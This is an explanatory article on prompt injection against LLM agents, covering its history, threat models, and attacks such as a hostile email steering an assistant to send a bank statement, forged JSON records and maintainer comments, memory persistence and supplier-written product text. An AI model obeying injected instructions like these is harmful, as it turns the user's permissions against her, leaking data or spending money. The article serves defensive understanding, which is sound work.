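# Prompt injection against LLM agents: who attacks, through which channels, and how the threat differs for coding, calendar and web-browsing agents

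## What is prompt injection, and why is it an attack by a third party?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker writes text that the model will read while doing some other task, and that text makes the model do something its user did not ask for. The attack matters most for agents, which are LLMs that work through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. An agent may read web pages, emails, invitations and code written by strangers, and it may also be able to send messages, run programs or spend money. A stranger who can steer the agent can use those abilities without logging in as the user.

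### One context for everything

A program around the model, called the "harness", runs an agent in a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which takes input from a user and has the model generate either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. The model only writes this request as text in an agreed format. The harness detects the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation record. It then passes the whole record back to the model, which generates the next step.

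That record is the context, all the text (and images) the model is given when it chooses what to do next. It holds the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, along with the user's request, the tool calls so far and their results. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, possibly exhausting the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can handle at once. So in a long task, the user's words may be a sentence or two near the top, followed by pages of other people's text.

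Developers use role tags to mark whether each part of the text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and they train the model to give these roles different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool results as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are in the same stream of tokens as the text they label, and the model respects them only as far as training has taught it to.

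### A summary of today's emails

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to her mailbox and asks it to summarize today's emails. The assistant has tools to list, search, read and send messages.

1. The harness puts the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into the context. The model emits a call to list today's messages.
2. Five senders and subject lines come back. The model emits calls to read all five.
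3. Four of the emails are ordinary. The fifth, from an address the user has never written to, looks like a query about an invoice. It contains a paragraph, worded as though the user had written it, which directs the assistant to find her latest bank statement and send it to an outside address before finishing the summary. The harness adds this email to the context as a tool result, exactly like the other four.
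4. The model chooses its next step from the whole context. If it treats the paragraph as part of an email, it writes the summary, perhaps with a warning. If it treats the paragraph as a request, it emits a search of the mailbox and then a call to the sending tool.
5. The harness runs whatever calls arrive. They are well formed, they come from the model, and they use permissions that the user granted. She gets her summary either way.

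The bad outcome of step 4 is a takeover, the point at which an agent in an existing conversation starts pursuing the attacker's goal with the user's permissions. The attacker needed no password, and the mail software had no bug in the usual sense. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to respond to her overnight emails and one of them leads it to share her bank statements. OpenAI adds that such broad requests make attacks easier. But even with a narrow request like the one in our example, a model that confuses the two kinds of text can be taken over.

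### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written program inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a username, directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it and delete a table. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers building applications on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, were making the same mistake by joining a fixed instruction to untrusted text.

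The standard fix for SQL injection has not worked for prompt injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison proposed a similar separation for language models, with one parameter for the instruction and others for named blocks of data. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already accepted a separate instruction and input, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling his proposed solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

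*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why the two attacks differ. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it in December 2025 for security professionals who, in his experience, keep assuming they are alike. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model has no such division between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a known class of flaw in which an attacker gets a privileged program to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Researchers disagree about whether the flaw is permanent, and some have tried to build the missing division into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025), for instance, gives data a different internal encoding from instructions.

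Measurements support the claim that ordinary models lack the division. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for it. Neither careful prompting nor further training produced reliable separation without making the models much less useful. Those models are old now. More recently, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell from the model's internal activations which tag was in force. Because the text never varied, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations.

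They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has released. With correct tags, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with all tags removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's. Writing in the style of a role left the same internal trace as the tag for that role, and when style and tag disagreed, the trace matched the style.

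This carries over to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, success rose from 2 per cent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most. That is a correlation. A separate experiment comes closer to showing cause: when Ye and colleagues had another model reword injected text that imitated the target's reasoning, keeping the argument and dropping the style, average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. (A rewrite can change more than style, of course, but the drop is large.)

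A model may still refuse a command it comes across, and Ye and colleagues separate two reasons why. It may recognize the text as tool output, which would protect it however the attacker phrased the command, or match the command to attacks it met in training, which protects it only against attacks that look familiar. An assistant that declines to send the bank statement in the email example may have learned only that sending bank statements to strangers is suspicious, without learning to tell who gave the command.

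### Three attacks under one name

On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup, Remoteli.io, released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users quickly found that they could give it their own instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records that they got it to repeat any phrase they liked, and Willison collected examples in which it disclosed its developer's instructions and issued a political threat. This is direct injection, in which the person typing to the application is the attacker and the developer is the victim.

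In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A dispute in June 2026 concerned an alleged jailbreak. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Statements gathered by Willison (2026) describe the alleged jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the government's report, denied that this bypassed anything. Either way, the request falls outside Willison's definition of prompt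 injection, and the people who typed it wanted the result themselves.

In the email example, the user is the victim. The attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the developer. They have no account and no conversation with the model, and can only write content that the agent may read. Much of the literature calls this indirect prompt injection.

Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. The US standards institute NIST recognises a direct and an indirect type, according to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security risks, also classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, fairly complains in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean. One technique can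 also serve two purposes. Ye and colleagues put imitation reasoning into user messages to extract forbidden answers, which is jailbreaking, and into a web page to make an agent upload its user's secrets, which is an attack on the user.

### Stating the threat model

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they can write, what they know and how often they can try. The practice is older than LLM agents. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems such as image classifiers. They argue that unless these are specified, a claim that a system is secure is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

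In the email example, the attacker might be anyone who knows the user's address, and his goal is to get a bank statement. He can send her an email but cannot change the system prompt, her request or the other messages. He may guess which assistant she uses, but he does not know what else is in her mailbox. He can try again after a failure, though he will probably never learn why the first attempt failed. Changing any of these assumptions changes the problem. For example, an attacker who subscribes to the same assistant can test emails on his own mailbox as often as he likes and send only the version that worked. Carlini and colleagues would have the defender assume an attacker at least this capable. Their rule, taken from cryptography, is that the attacker knows how the defence works, and that only small, replaceable secrets such as keys may stay hidden.

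Attack success rates also depend on the threat model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing such rates across threat models. Ye and colleagues' own test with an agent shows how much the rate can change with one assumption about what the attacker knows how to write. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. When the page carried only a command faked to look like the user's, the attack worked in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26 per cent. When the page also carried text in the style of the model's reasoning, the rates were 56 to 70 per cent. Both versions used the same agents, the same goal and a web page as the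 channel, and neither allowed the attacker a second try.

### From a user's trick to an outsider's attack

Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported prompt injection in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and the report then stayed private. Willison (2025) credits the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on GPT-3. In September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3 print a taunt instead of translating it. The next day, 12 September, Willison proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name, unaware that it had already been suggested. By 16 September his amusement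 had turned to concern, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022).

Preamble published its report on 22 September. In a comment on Schneier's (2022) post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems*, Cefalu said the report was published because of that month's news and because people had begun to use the attack. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) also puts Cefalu first and credits Goodside with making the attack public.

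In all these early demonstrations, someone typed into the application under attack. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues asked in *Not what you've signed up for*, "what if it is not the user prompting?" An attacker could leave instructions where a model would later retrieve them, or send them to the victim, without ever using the application. To test this, they built a chat application with mock content and GPT-4 as one of its models, and gave it tools for searching, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and keeping notes. In one test, an incoming email led the model to look up the user's contacts and forward the injected text to them, spreading it like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the attack to its notes, and a fresh session retrieved it when the user asked about the previous conversation.

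Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own machines, and the assistant followed them, in most cases for the rest of the session. It even followed prompts that its filters would have caught if a user had typed them. Often the instructions only had to state a goal. When told to get the user's name without raising suspicion, the assistant made small talk about the user's plans and job before asking for it. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, was harder to steer, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. These tests showed that each attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would succeed.

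By November 2025, OpenAI was defining prompt injection as an attack by a third party. OpenAI writes that early AI systems were conversations between a single user and a single AI, whereas a conversation today may include content from many sources. In this account, prompt injection is a kind of social engineering, closer to a phishing email than to a malformed database query, in which a third party ("not the user and not the AI") misleads the model by inserting malicious instructions into the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, which is shorter and undated, also requires the attacker to be a third party. Goodside's translation trick, which led Willison to name the attack, would no longer qualify under this definition because the user wrote it himself.

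## What does an attacker gain by taking over a conversation already under way?

In the email example, taking over the user's conversation gives the attacker access to her bank statement and to a tool that reaches her mailbox. He could talk to the same model through his own account, as anyone can, but that conversation would have neither. The user's assistant works under her login, so the mail server handles its requests as hers, and she may have allowed it to send messages without checking each one. People who get those messages will believe that she wrote them, and she will probably believe the assistant's summary.

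None of these advantages comes from the model itself. An attacker with a better model of his own still has no access to the victim's mailbox, so he has good reason to steer a weaker model that already has it.

### The aim in notation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, a method for improving injected text automatically, write the situation down compactly. Call the user's task τ, the agent's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the observations (whatever the tools return) o₁, o₂ and so on. At step t the model chooses its next action from the context:

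cₜ = (τ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

aₜ = Agent(cₜ)

The attacker can neither read nor change τ. He controls one observation, which he fills with a text p, and he has a target action a* in mind. He wants the p that gives the highest value of

Pr[a* is among the agent's actions, given that one observation is p]

In the email example, a₁ lists the messages and a₂ reads them. The fifth email puts p into o₂, and the attacker hopes that a₃ will search for the bank statement and a₄ will call the sending tool. He gets more than one chance because o₂ is part of every later context. The formula also doesn't cover whether the user gets her summary, which matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden but not to one who only wants a* to happen.

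### The confused deputy

David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" goes back to Hardy (1988), whose paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

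Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. He rejects several obvious patches, such as having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because they miss other sensitive files or block legitimate requests. His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

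An agent is in a similar position because it acts with the user's authority on a context that strangers help to write. Attackers who inject text exploit the gap between an agent's access and its authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this gap with a case that involves no attacker. A company's invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts.

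The comparison is looser in one respect, because a language model has no separate code for handling the attacker's instructions. Hardy's compiler used separate lines of code to write the statistics and the debugging output, so it could have kept its two authorities apart if its programmers had given it the means. Capabilities can still limit which files an agent accesses, but they don't determine whose instructions it is following when it does. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused deputy attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input should not influence what a system treats as trusted.

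Hardy's compiler was doing its ordinary job when it wrote debugging output to the file a user had named. Only the file name was malicious. Many attacks on agents likewise need only a malicious value in an otherwise ordinary action.

### Hijacking the task or changing its result

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different design for web agents, distinguishes two attacker goals. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker gets the agent to take actions outside the user's task, such as signing in to the user's bank and wiring the attacker money. The paper compares this to controlling the input of a function that runs any code it receives. In outcome manipulation, the agent still carries out the user's task, but the attacker changes the result. For example, if a user asks for a watch from a well-known brand, a seller's injected text might get the agent to buy another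 maker's copy. This is more like changing a variable in a running program, which can send the program down a different existing branch but cannot add a new one.

The theft of the bank statement is a hijack, because summarizing emails doesn't involve sending any. If the user had instead asked her assistant to pay the invoice, the attacker would need to change only the account number. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that keep information between requests, describes this kind of attack on the flow of data, which needs no explicit malicious instruction. The agent can follow every step the user intended and still send the money to the attacker's account.

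*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) ranks hijacks, in which the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choosing, as more severe than changes to a value in a legitimate call. This ranking reflects the attacker's control better than the victim's loss, since a redirected payment can cost more than an unwanted email. Russinovich's defence takes a fixed pattern associated with obeying embedded instructions and subtracts it from the model's internal activations wherever the model reads tool results. In his tests on open-weight models, this largely stopped hijacks but only reduced the manipulation of values. His probes could detect the decision to obey a hijack while the model read the injected text, but they detected a changed value only when the model was writing it into its tool call.

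He also keeps a separate class for delegated authority, in which the user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The agent is arguably correct to obey the document, and the mistake was the user's decision to trust it.

### Corrupting only what the agent takes as fact

An attacker can forge the facts an agent relies on without changing its task or its choice of tools. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft, posted the paper in July 2026.

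It depends on a division inside the data. When an assistant reads an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the message's identifier, while a stranger may have written the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues call these trusted and untrusted data. Write I for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and X for the attacker's addition, which he can place only in U. An ordinary injected instruction works if

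LLM(I, T, U + X) ≈ LLM(I + X, T, U)

which means that the model behaves as though X had been among its instructions. Data injection works if

LLM(I, T, U + X) ≈ LLM(I, T + X, U)

so that the model behaves as though the tool itself had vouched for X.

An attacker can forge records in a tool's output by imitating the punctuation that separates them. Tools often return data in a format such as JSON, where quotation marks, colons and braces show where one field or record stops and the next starts. An email body can contain text laid out like the end of one email and the beginning of another, with a different sender. The tool escapes the attacker's quotation marks, meaning it marks them as ordinary characters, so a conventional program still treats the text as part of one email. A model often reads it as two, even when the punctuation is wrong. With GPT-5.2, forged records succeeded in 41.8 per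 cent of attempts when they used escaped quotation marks and in 38.8 per cent when they used dollar signs instead.

Choi and colleagues built three main attacks on real products:

- **Button identifiers.** A user asks a web agent to summarize the reviews of a product. The agent's page reader turns the page into a list of elements and gives each a number. The attacker's review contains what looks like another entry in this list, a button for reading more, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The agent clicks to see more reviews and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in order. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers.
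- **Author names.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested in a discussion on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The coding agents generally refused to run commands suggested by strangers. The attacker's comment therefore contains a forged second comment, with a maintainer's name and role, that recommends his command. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted it.
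- **Tool records.** A developer asks the agent to review a proposed change to the code and merge it if it looks good. The attacker puts into the description a forged record of a tool call that has already fetched the code, along with a harmless result. The same three coding agents reviewed the harmless version and moved to merge the malicious one.

The products did ask for approval before acting. Claude in Chrome's dialog did not specify which element Claude was about to click. Claude Code's dialog described the attacker's command as the maintainer's suggestion, so even a careful user would have had good reason to approve it.

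Choi and colleagues also asked six models from late 2025 simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attacks on JSON data and 33.3 to 100 per cent of attacks on web page data. They then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Of 108 data injections, 49.1 per cent succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent of the benchmark's 935 ordinary instruction attacks. A filter trained to recognize injected instructions caught none of the 108. Only a strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped them all, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent.

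The gap between 49.1 and 0.2 per cent probably overstates how much safer agents are against injected instructions than against forged records. AgentDojo's attacks date from 2024, so developers have had time to train against such attacks, whereas the forged records were new. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, which makes them weaker than attacks that adapt. On another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chen and colleagues raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 32.9 to 47.8 per cent by revising the injected text after each failure.

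The attacker also has to know the format in which the agent receives data. He can learn it from a program that runs on his own machine, but a format that exists only on a company's servers is harder to get. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that his team had extracted such formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini by jailbreaking them. He said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". No one had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

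### Is forged data still prompt injection?

Choi and colleagues class their attack as a kind of indirect prompt injection because the attacker has the same position and powers as in other indirect injections, and the agent ends up doing something its user did not intend. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in external content. The label fits less well under that definition, because a false sender's name is not an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) keeps to his test of whether trusted and untrusted content have been mixed, which covers forged data.

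In the GitHub attack, the forged comment contains a command, and the developer has asked the agent to follow the maintainer's advice. The agent is right to follow that advice, but it mistakes the attacker's comment for the maintainer's. A defence that looks for text trying to give orders will find only a normal suggestion.

A definition of prompt injection based on effect has to exclude ordinary lies, or every fake review would count. Piet and colleagues exclude content that would also deceive a human or a conventional program. Their definition leaves out glowing reviews for the second-best headphones but covers a review that gets the agent to ignore the user's budget. The forged records count as prompt injection under this test because a strict parser would have read them correctly. An email with a plausible invoice and a fraudster's account number does not count if an accounts clerk would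 have paid it too. The line is blurry in practice, since some clerks would catch a fraud that others would miss, but it does separate a weakness of agents from ordinary fraud.

### Keeping the user from noticing

A user who sees her assistant emailing a bank statement to a stranger can stop it, call her bank and change her password. Attackers therefore often try to hide the attack as well, and the easiest way is to let the agent finish the task the user gave it.

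*Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker offers a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the tool's description, the attacker instructs the agent to call a logging tool after it finishes the legitimate work. The user still gets a correct answer, but the logging tool gives the attacker a record of the interaction. In Willison's example of an attack by email, the attacker has the assistant forward password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox to hide the attack.

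Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded in 47.8 per cent of 510 AgentDojo cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 28.8 per cent of all cases, the attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's task, so about six in ten successful attacks left the user with what she had asked for. With Qwen3.5-27B, fewer than four in ten did. A finished task is weak evidence of concealment, because the agent might still mention in its answer that it had sent an odd email. A public attack competition scored concealment directly, and its results appear later with the success rates.

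Attackers can also hide text from the user while leaving it visible to the model. *HackedGPT* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable on flaws in ChatGPT, describes a bug in how the website displayed code blocks. Anything after the first word on a block's opening line was hidden from the screen but stayed in the conversation, where the model would read it at the next turn.

### How long a takeover lasts

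The shortest takeover lasts a single step, such as the click on "Buy Now", after which the agent goes back to the reviews. But the injected text stays in the context and can influence every later action until the conversation ends or the harness removes the text. Most of the Bing Chat takeovers in 2023 lasted that long.

Tenable's researchers showed how an attack can outlast the session. To protect users' data from malicious pages, ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read the web without access to the user's memories or conversation. The researchers put instructions in a blog comment and asked for a summary of the blog. SearchGPT followed the comment and ended its summary with further instructions, this time for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, those instructions were in the conversation as part of ChatGPT's own previous reply. ChatGPT followed them and leaked private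 information through image URLs. The separation did not protect the data because SearchGPT's output still reached ChatGPT, which had access to it.

In another version, the injected text got ChatGPT to save a memory telling it to include the leak in every answer. Because ChatGPT added saved memories to its system prompt, text from a stranger's blog comment reappeared in later sessions in the part of the context that models are trained to obey first. Tenable did most of this work, including the published memory demonstration, on GPT-4o, but confirmed that several of the flaws also affected GPT-5. It worked with OpenAI to fix some of them.

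When several people or agents share a store of memories, an injection saved during one conversation may later affect a different user or agent. OpenAI tells companies to test whether harmful influence persists "across tasks or users". An injection spreads by itself when the action it triggers copies the injected text into something that another agent will read. The email worm in Greshake and colleagues' tests spread this way.

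### When a takeover does harm

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* applies source-sink analysis, a standard method from software security, in which an attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the system, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation like those that researchers used against Google's Gemini. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An agent that obeys an attacker but has no such capability poses little danger. OpenAI reports that attackers targeting ChatGPT most often try to send secret information from a conversation to an outsider, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses.

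Willison's "lethal trifecta" for data theft is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Even an agent that can only load an image or show the user a link meets the last condition, because the address can contain stolen data. The three conditions can also come from different tools. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* relays a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A poisoned web page led the agent to collect credentials from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. OpenAI's account suggests that this is too strong for a single attempt, but an attacker can try many times, and the trifecta still identifies what he could get.

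Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens these conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a human who approves its actions.

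All three frameworks catch the stolen bank statement. They come apart when the email assistant has different tools:

| Tools, and what the attacker achieves | Source and sink | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and send: a bank statement goes to the attacker | Email; sending tool | All three conditions | A, B and C: needs supervision |
| Read and delete: messages disappear | Email; deletion tool | No external communication, so no warning | A, B and C: needs supervision |
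| Read and pay: an invoice is paid into the wrong account | Email; payment tool | Covers theft of data, not of money | A, B and C: needs supervision |
| Read only: the summary gives a false sender | Email; no sink in the software | No external communication, so no warning | A and B only: allowed |

The trifecta works as a test for data theft, but someone who used it as a general safety check would approve an assistant that can delete every email in the mailbox. Source-sink analysis is the most flexible of the three, but it depends on the designer thinking of every sink. The last row is hard to cover with any of the three. Choi and colleagues got both ChatGPT and Claude to attribute an email to a forged sender, and a user who believes her manager wrote it may follow its instructions. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, but considers that outcome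 less serious.

Meta works through the first row with a hypothetical Email-Bot. Removing [A] means the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. This works if ordinary software checks the real sender before the message reaches the model, but a forged sender can defeat a check done by the model. Removing [C] means the bot writes only to trusted recipients or a human approves each draft. Meta warns that users may confirm without looking. The coding agents' approval dialogs were worse because their explanations were based on forged data. A limit on recipients, enforced outside the model, avoids this problem.

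The Rule of Two also counts properties per session, on the assumption that a new session starts with a fresh context, but stored memory carries over between sessions. An assistant could read the web on Monday with no access to private data, save a memory, and open the mailbox on Tuesday with no access to the web. Each session satisfies the rule, but an attacker who reached the assistant on Monday can still influence Tuesday's session unless the designer also counts the memory as untrustworthy input.

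## Who can place text where an agent will read it?

The first question in Meta's Rule of Two is whether an agent processes untrustworthy inputs. To answer it, a designer has to work out who could have written each input. Many inputs have several authors. A product page in an online shop contains the shop's text, the seller's description, reviews by strangers and perhaps an advertisement, and an agent that opens the page may receive all of it in a single tool result.

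*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do. Attackers at the lowest level can post issues and code comments in repositories or publish documentation and web pages. Those at the middle level can also publish tools and extensions, and those at the top can also tamper with network traffic. The ranking is for coding assistants, but it works for other agents too. Most attackers on agents need only the lowest level, which requires only an account on a website or the victim's email address.

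### The attackers

The attackers with the least control write on someone else's site. A commenter or reviewer controls one text box on a page whose owner is honest. A marketplace seller usually controls more, including the product's title, description and pictures. An advertiser can pay to appear on pages they have no other connection with.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which agents shop in a working imitation of an online store. The attacker, acting as a reviewer or seller, can write only reviews, their ratings and product data. Some attacks harm other sellers rather than the user. For example, a seller's injected text might make a shopper's agent give a competitor's product a bad rating or cancel an order with that competitor. Across two browser agents, each tested with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on sellers were the most likely to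 succeed. Attacks on the user succeeded in roughly half of the runs and mostly left the shopping task intact, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Text from a review box can also reach a company's chatbot. Many of these chatbots answer from a knowledge base, a store of documents that the software searches for each question. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that if this store takes in product reviews or support tickets, any customer can add text to it through a legitimate channel. A single document can then affect every user whose question retrieves it.

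The owner of a site controls the whole page, including the parts that a browser doesn't display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that site owners embed instructions to agents for both offensive and defensive purposes, partly because web agents don't consistently respect the rules that sites publish for automated visitors. An instruction that stops an agent from reading a page its user asked it to summarize works by the same mechanism as one used for theft, though it may not count as an attack.

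Reviewers and site owners have to wait for an agent to visit the page, but anyone who knows a person's email address can target that person with an email or, often, a calendar invitation.

A collaborator on a shared document got edit access from the user or one of her colleagues, unless the document is open to anyone with the link. An outsider can get the same access by taking over a colleague's account. A collaborator probably knows more about the user's work than a stranger does, which helps him write something that fits in. He can also wait until the user has read the document. If he adds a paragraph the next day, she has no particular reason to reread it before asking her assistant to summarize it.

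Developers also have to worry about strangers and the authors of software packages. On a public repository, a stranger can usually open an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a change. A package's author can put text in its documentation or code, and that text arrives on a developer's machine when she installs the package.

The last attacker supplies a product, tool or service that the agent uses. This attacker is the hardest to classify because the agent is supposed to rely on at least some of what they write.

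### The channels compared

A delivery channel is the kind of content that carries the injected text into the agent's context. In a push channel, the attacker sends the content to a chosen victim. In other channels, the victim's agent has to come across it.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Pushed or found | What makes the agent read it | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, or someone who has broken into the site | Found, unless the attacker sends a link | A search, a link or a request about the page | Only if the text is visible and she opens the page |
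| User comment or review | Usually anyone with an account | Found | Opening the page it appears on | Perhaps, if she reads that far |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Pushed | A request to summarize, search or answer mail | If she opens it and the text is visible |
| Invitation | Often anyone who knows the address | Pushed | A question about her schedule | The title, probably; a long description, less often |
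| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, or the author of a file she uploads | Either | A request about the document, or a search of her files | Not if the text is hidden or newer than her last reading |
| Repository file | Contributors whose changes the maintainers accept; package authors | Found, or installed with other code | Opening the project or searching it | A reviewer might; few people read every file they install |
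| Tool result | The tool's supplier, and anyone whose text the tool fetches | Depends on the tool | A tool call | Only if she checks the raw result |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Arrives with the tool | Connecting the tool | Only if the software shows her the full description |
| Image | Anyone who can send or post one | Depends on where the image appears | Opening it with a model that can read images | Not if the text is too faint to see |

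These rows overlap. For example, an email reaches the agent as a tool result and may contain an image. Even if a designer trusts a mail tool because a reputable company supplies it, the designer still has to distrust the emails it returns.

### When the supplier is the attacker

A company that wants an agent to recommend its product can legitimately write in the product's own record. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies how a company could use that access to attack proactive agents, which decide for themselves when to offer help. The attacker in the study can write only content attached to his own product. He can't change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, the public facts about the products, or the user's private data, and he knows nothing about the user.

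He overcomes that last handicap by getting the agent to personalize the sales pitch. The injected text instructs the agent to centre the recommendation on his product, relate it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with a next step, such as preparing a setup checklist. The same text works for every user because it contains no user details. In Wang and colleagues' example, the text imitates a platform notice assigning his product as the one to propose.

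A test of the attack covered 144 decision tasks in each of three simulated environments, and each task offered three products. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, took turns as the user. Replacing neutral text in the product record with the injected text raised the average rate at which simulated users chose the supplier's product from 9.5 to 86.9 per cent in one environment, from 15.9 to 62.8 per cent in another and from 27.0 to 60.6 per cent in the third.

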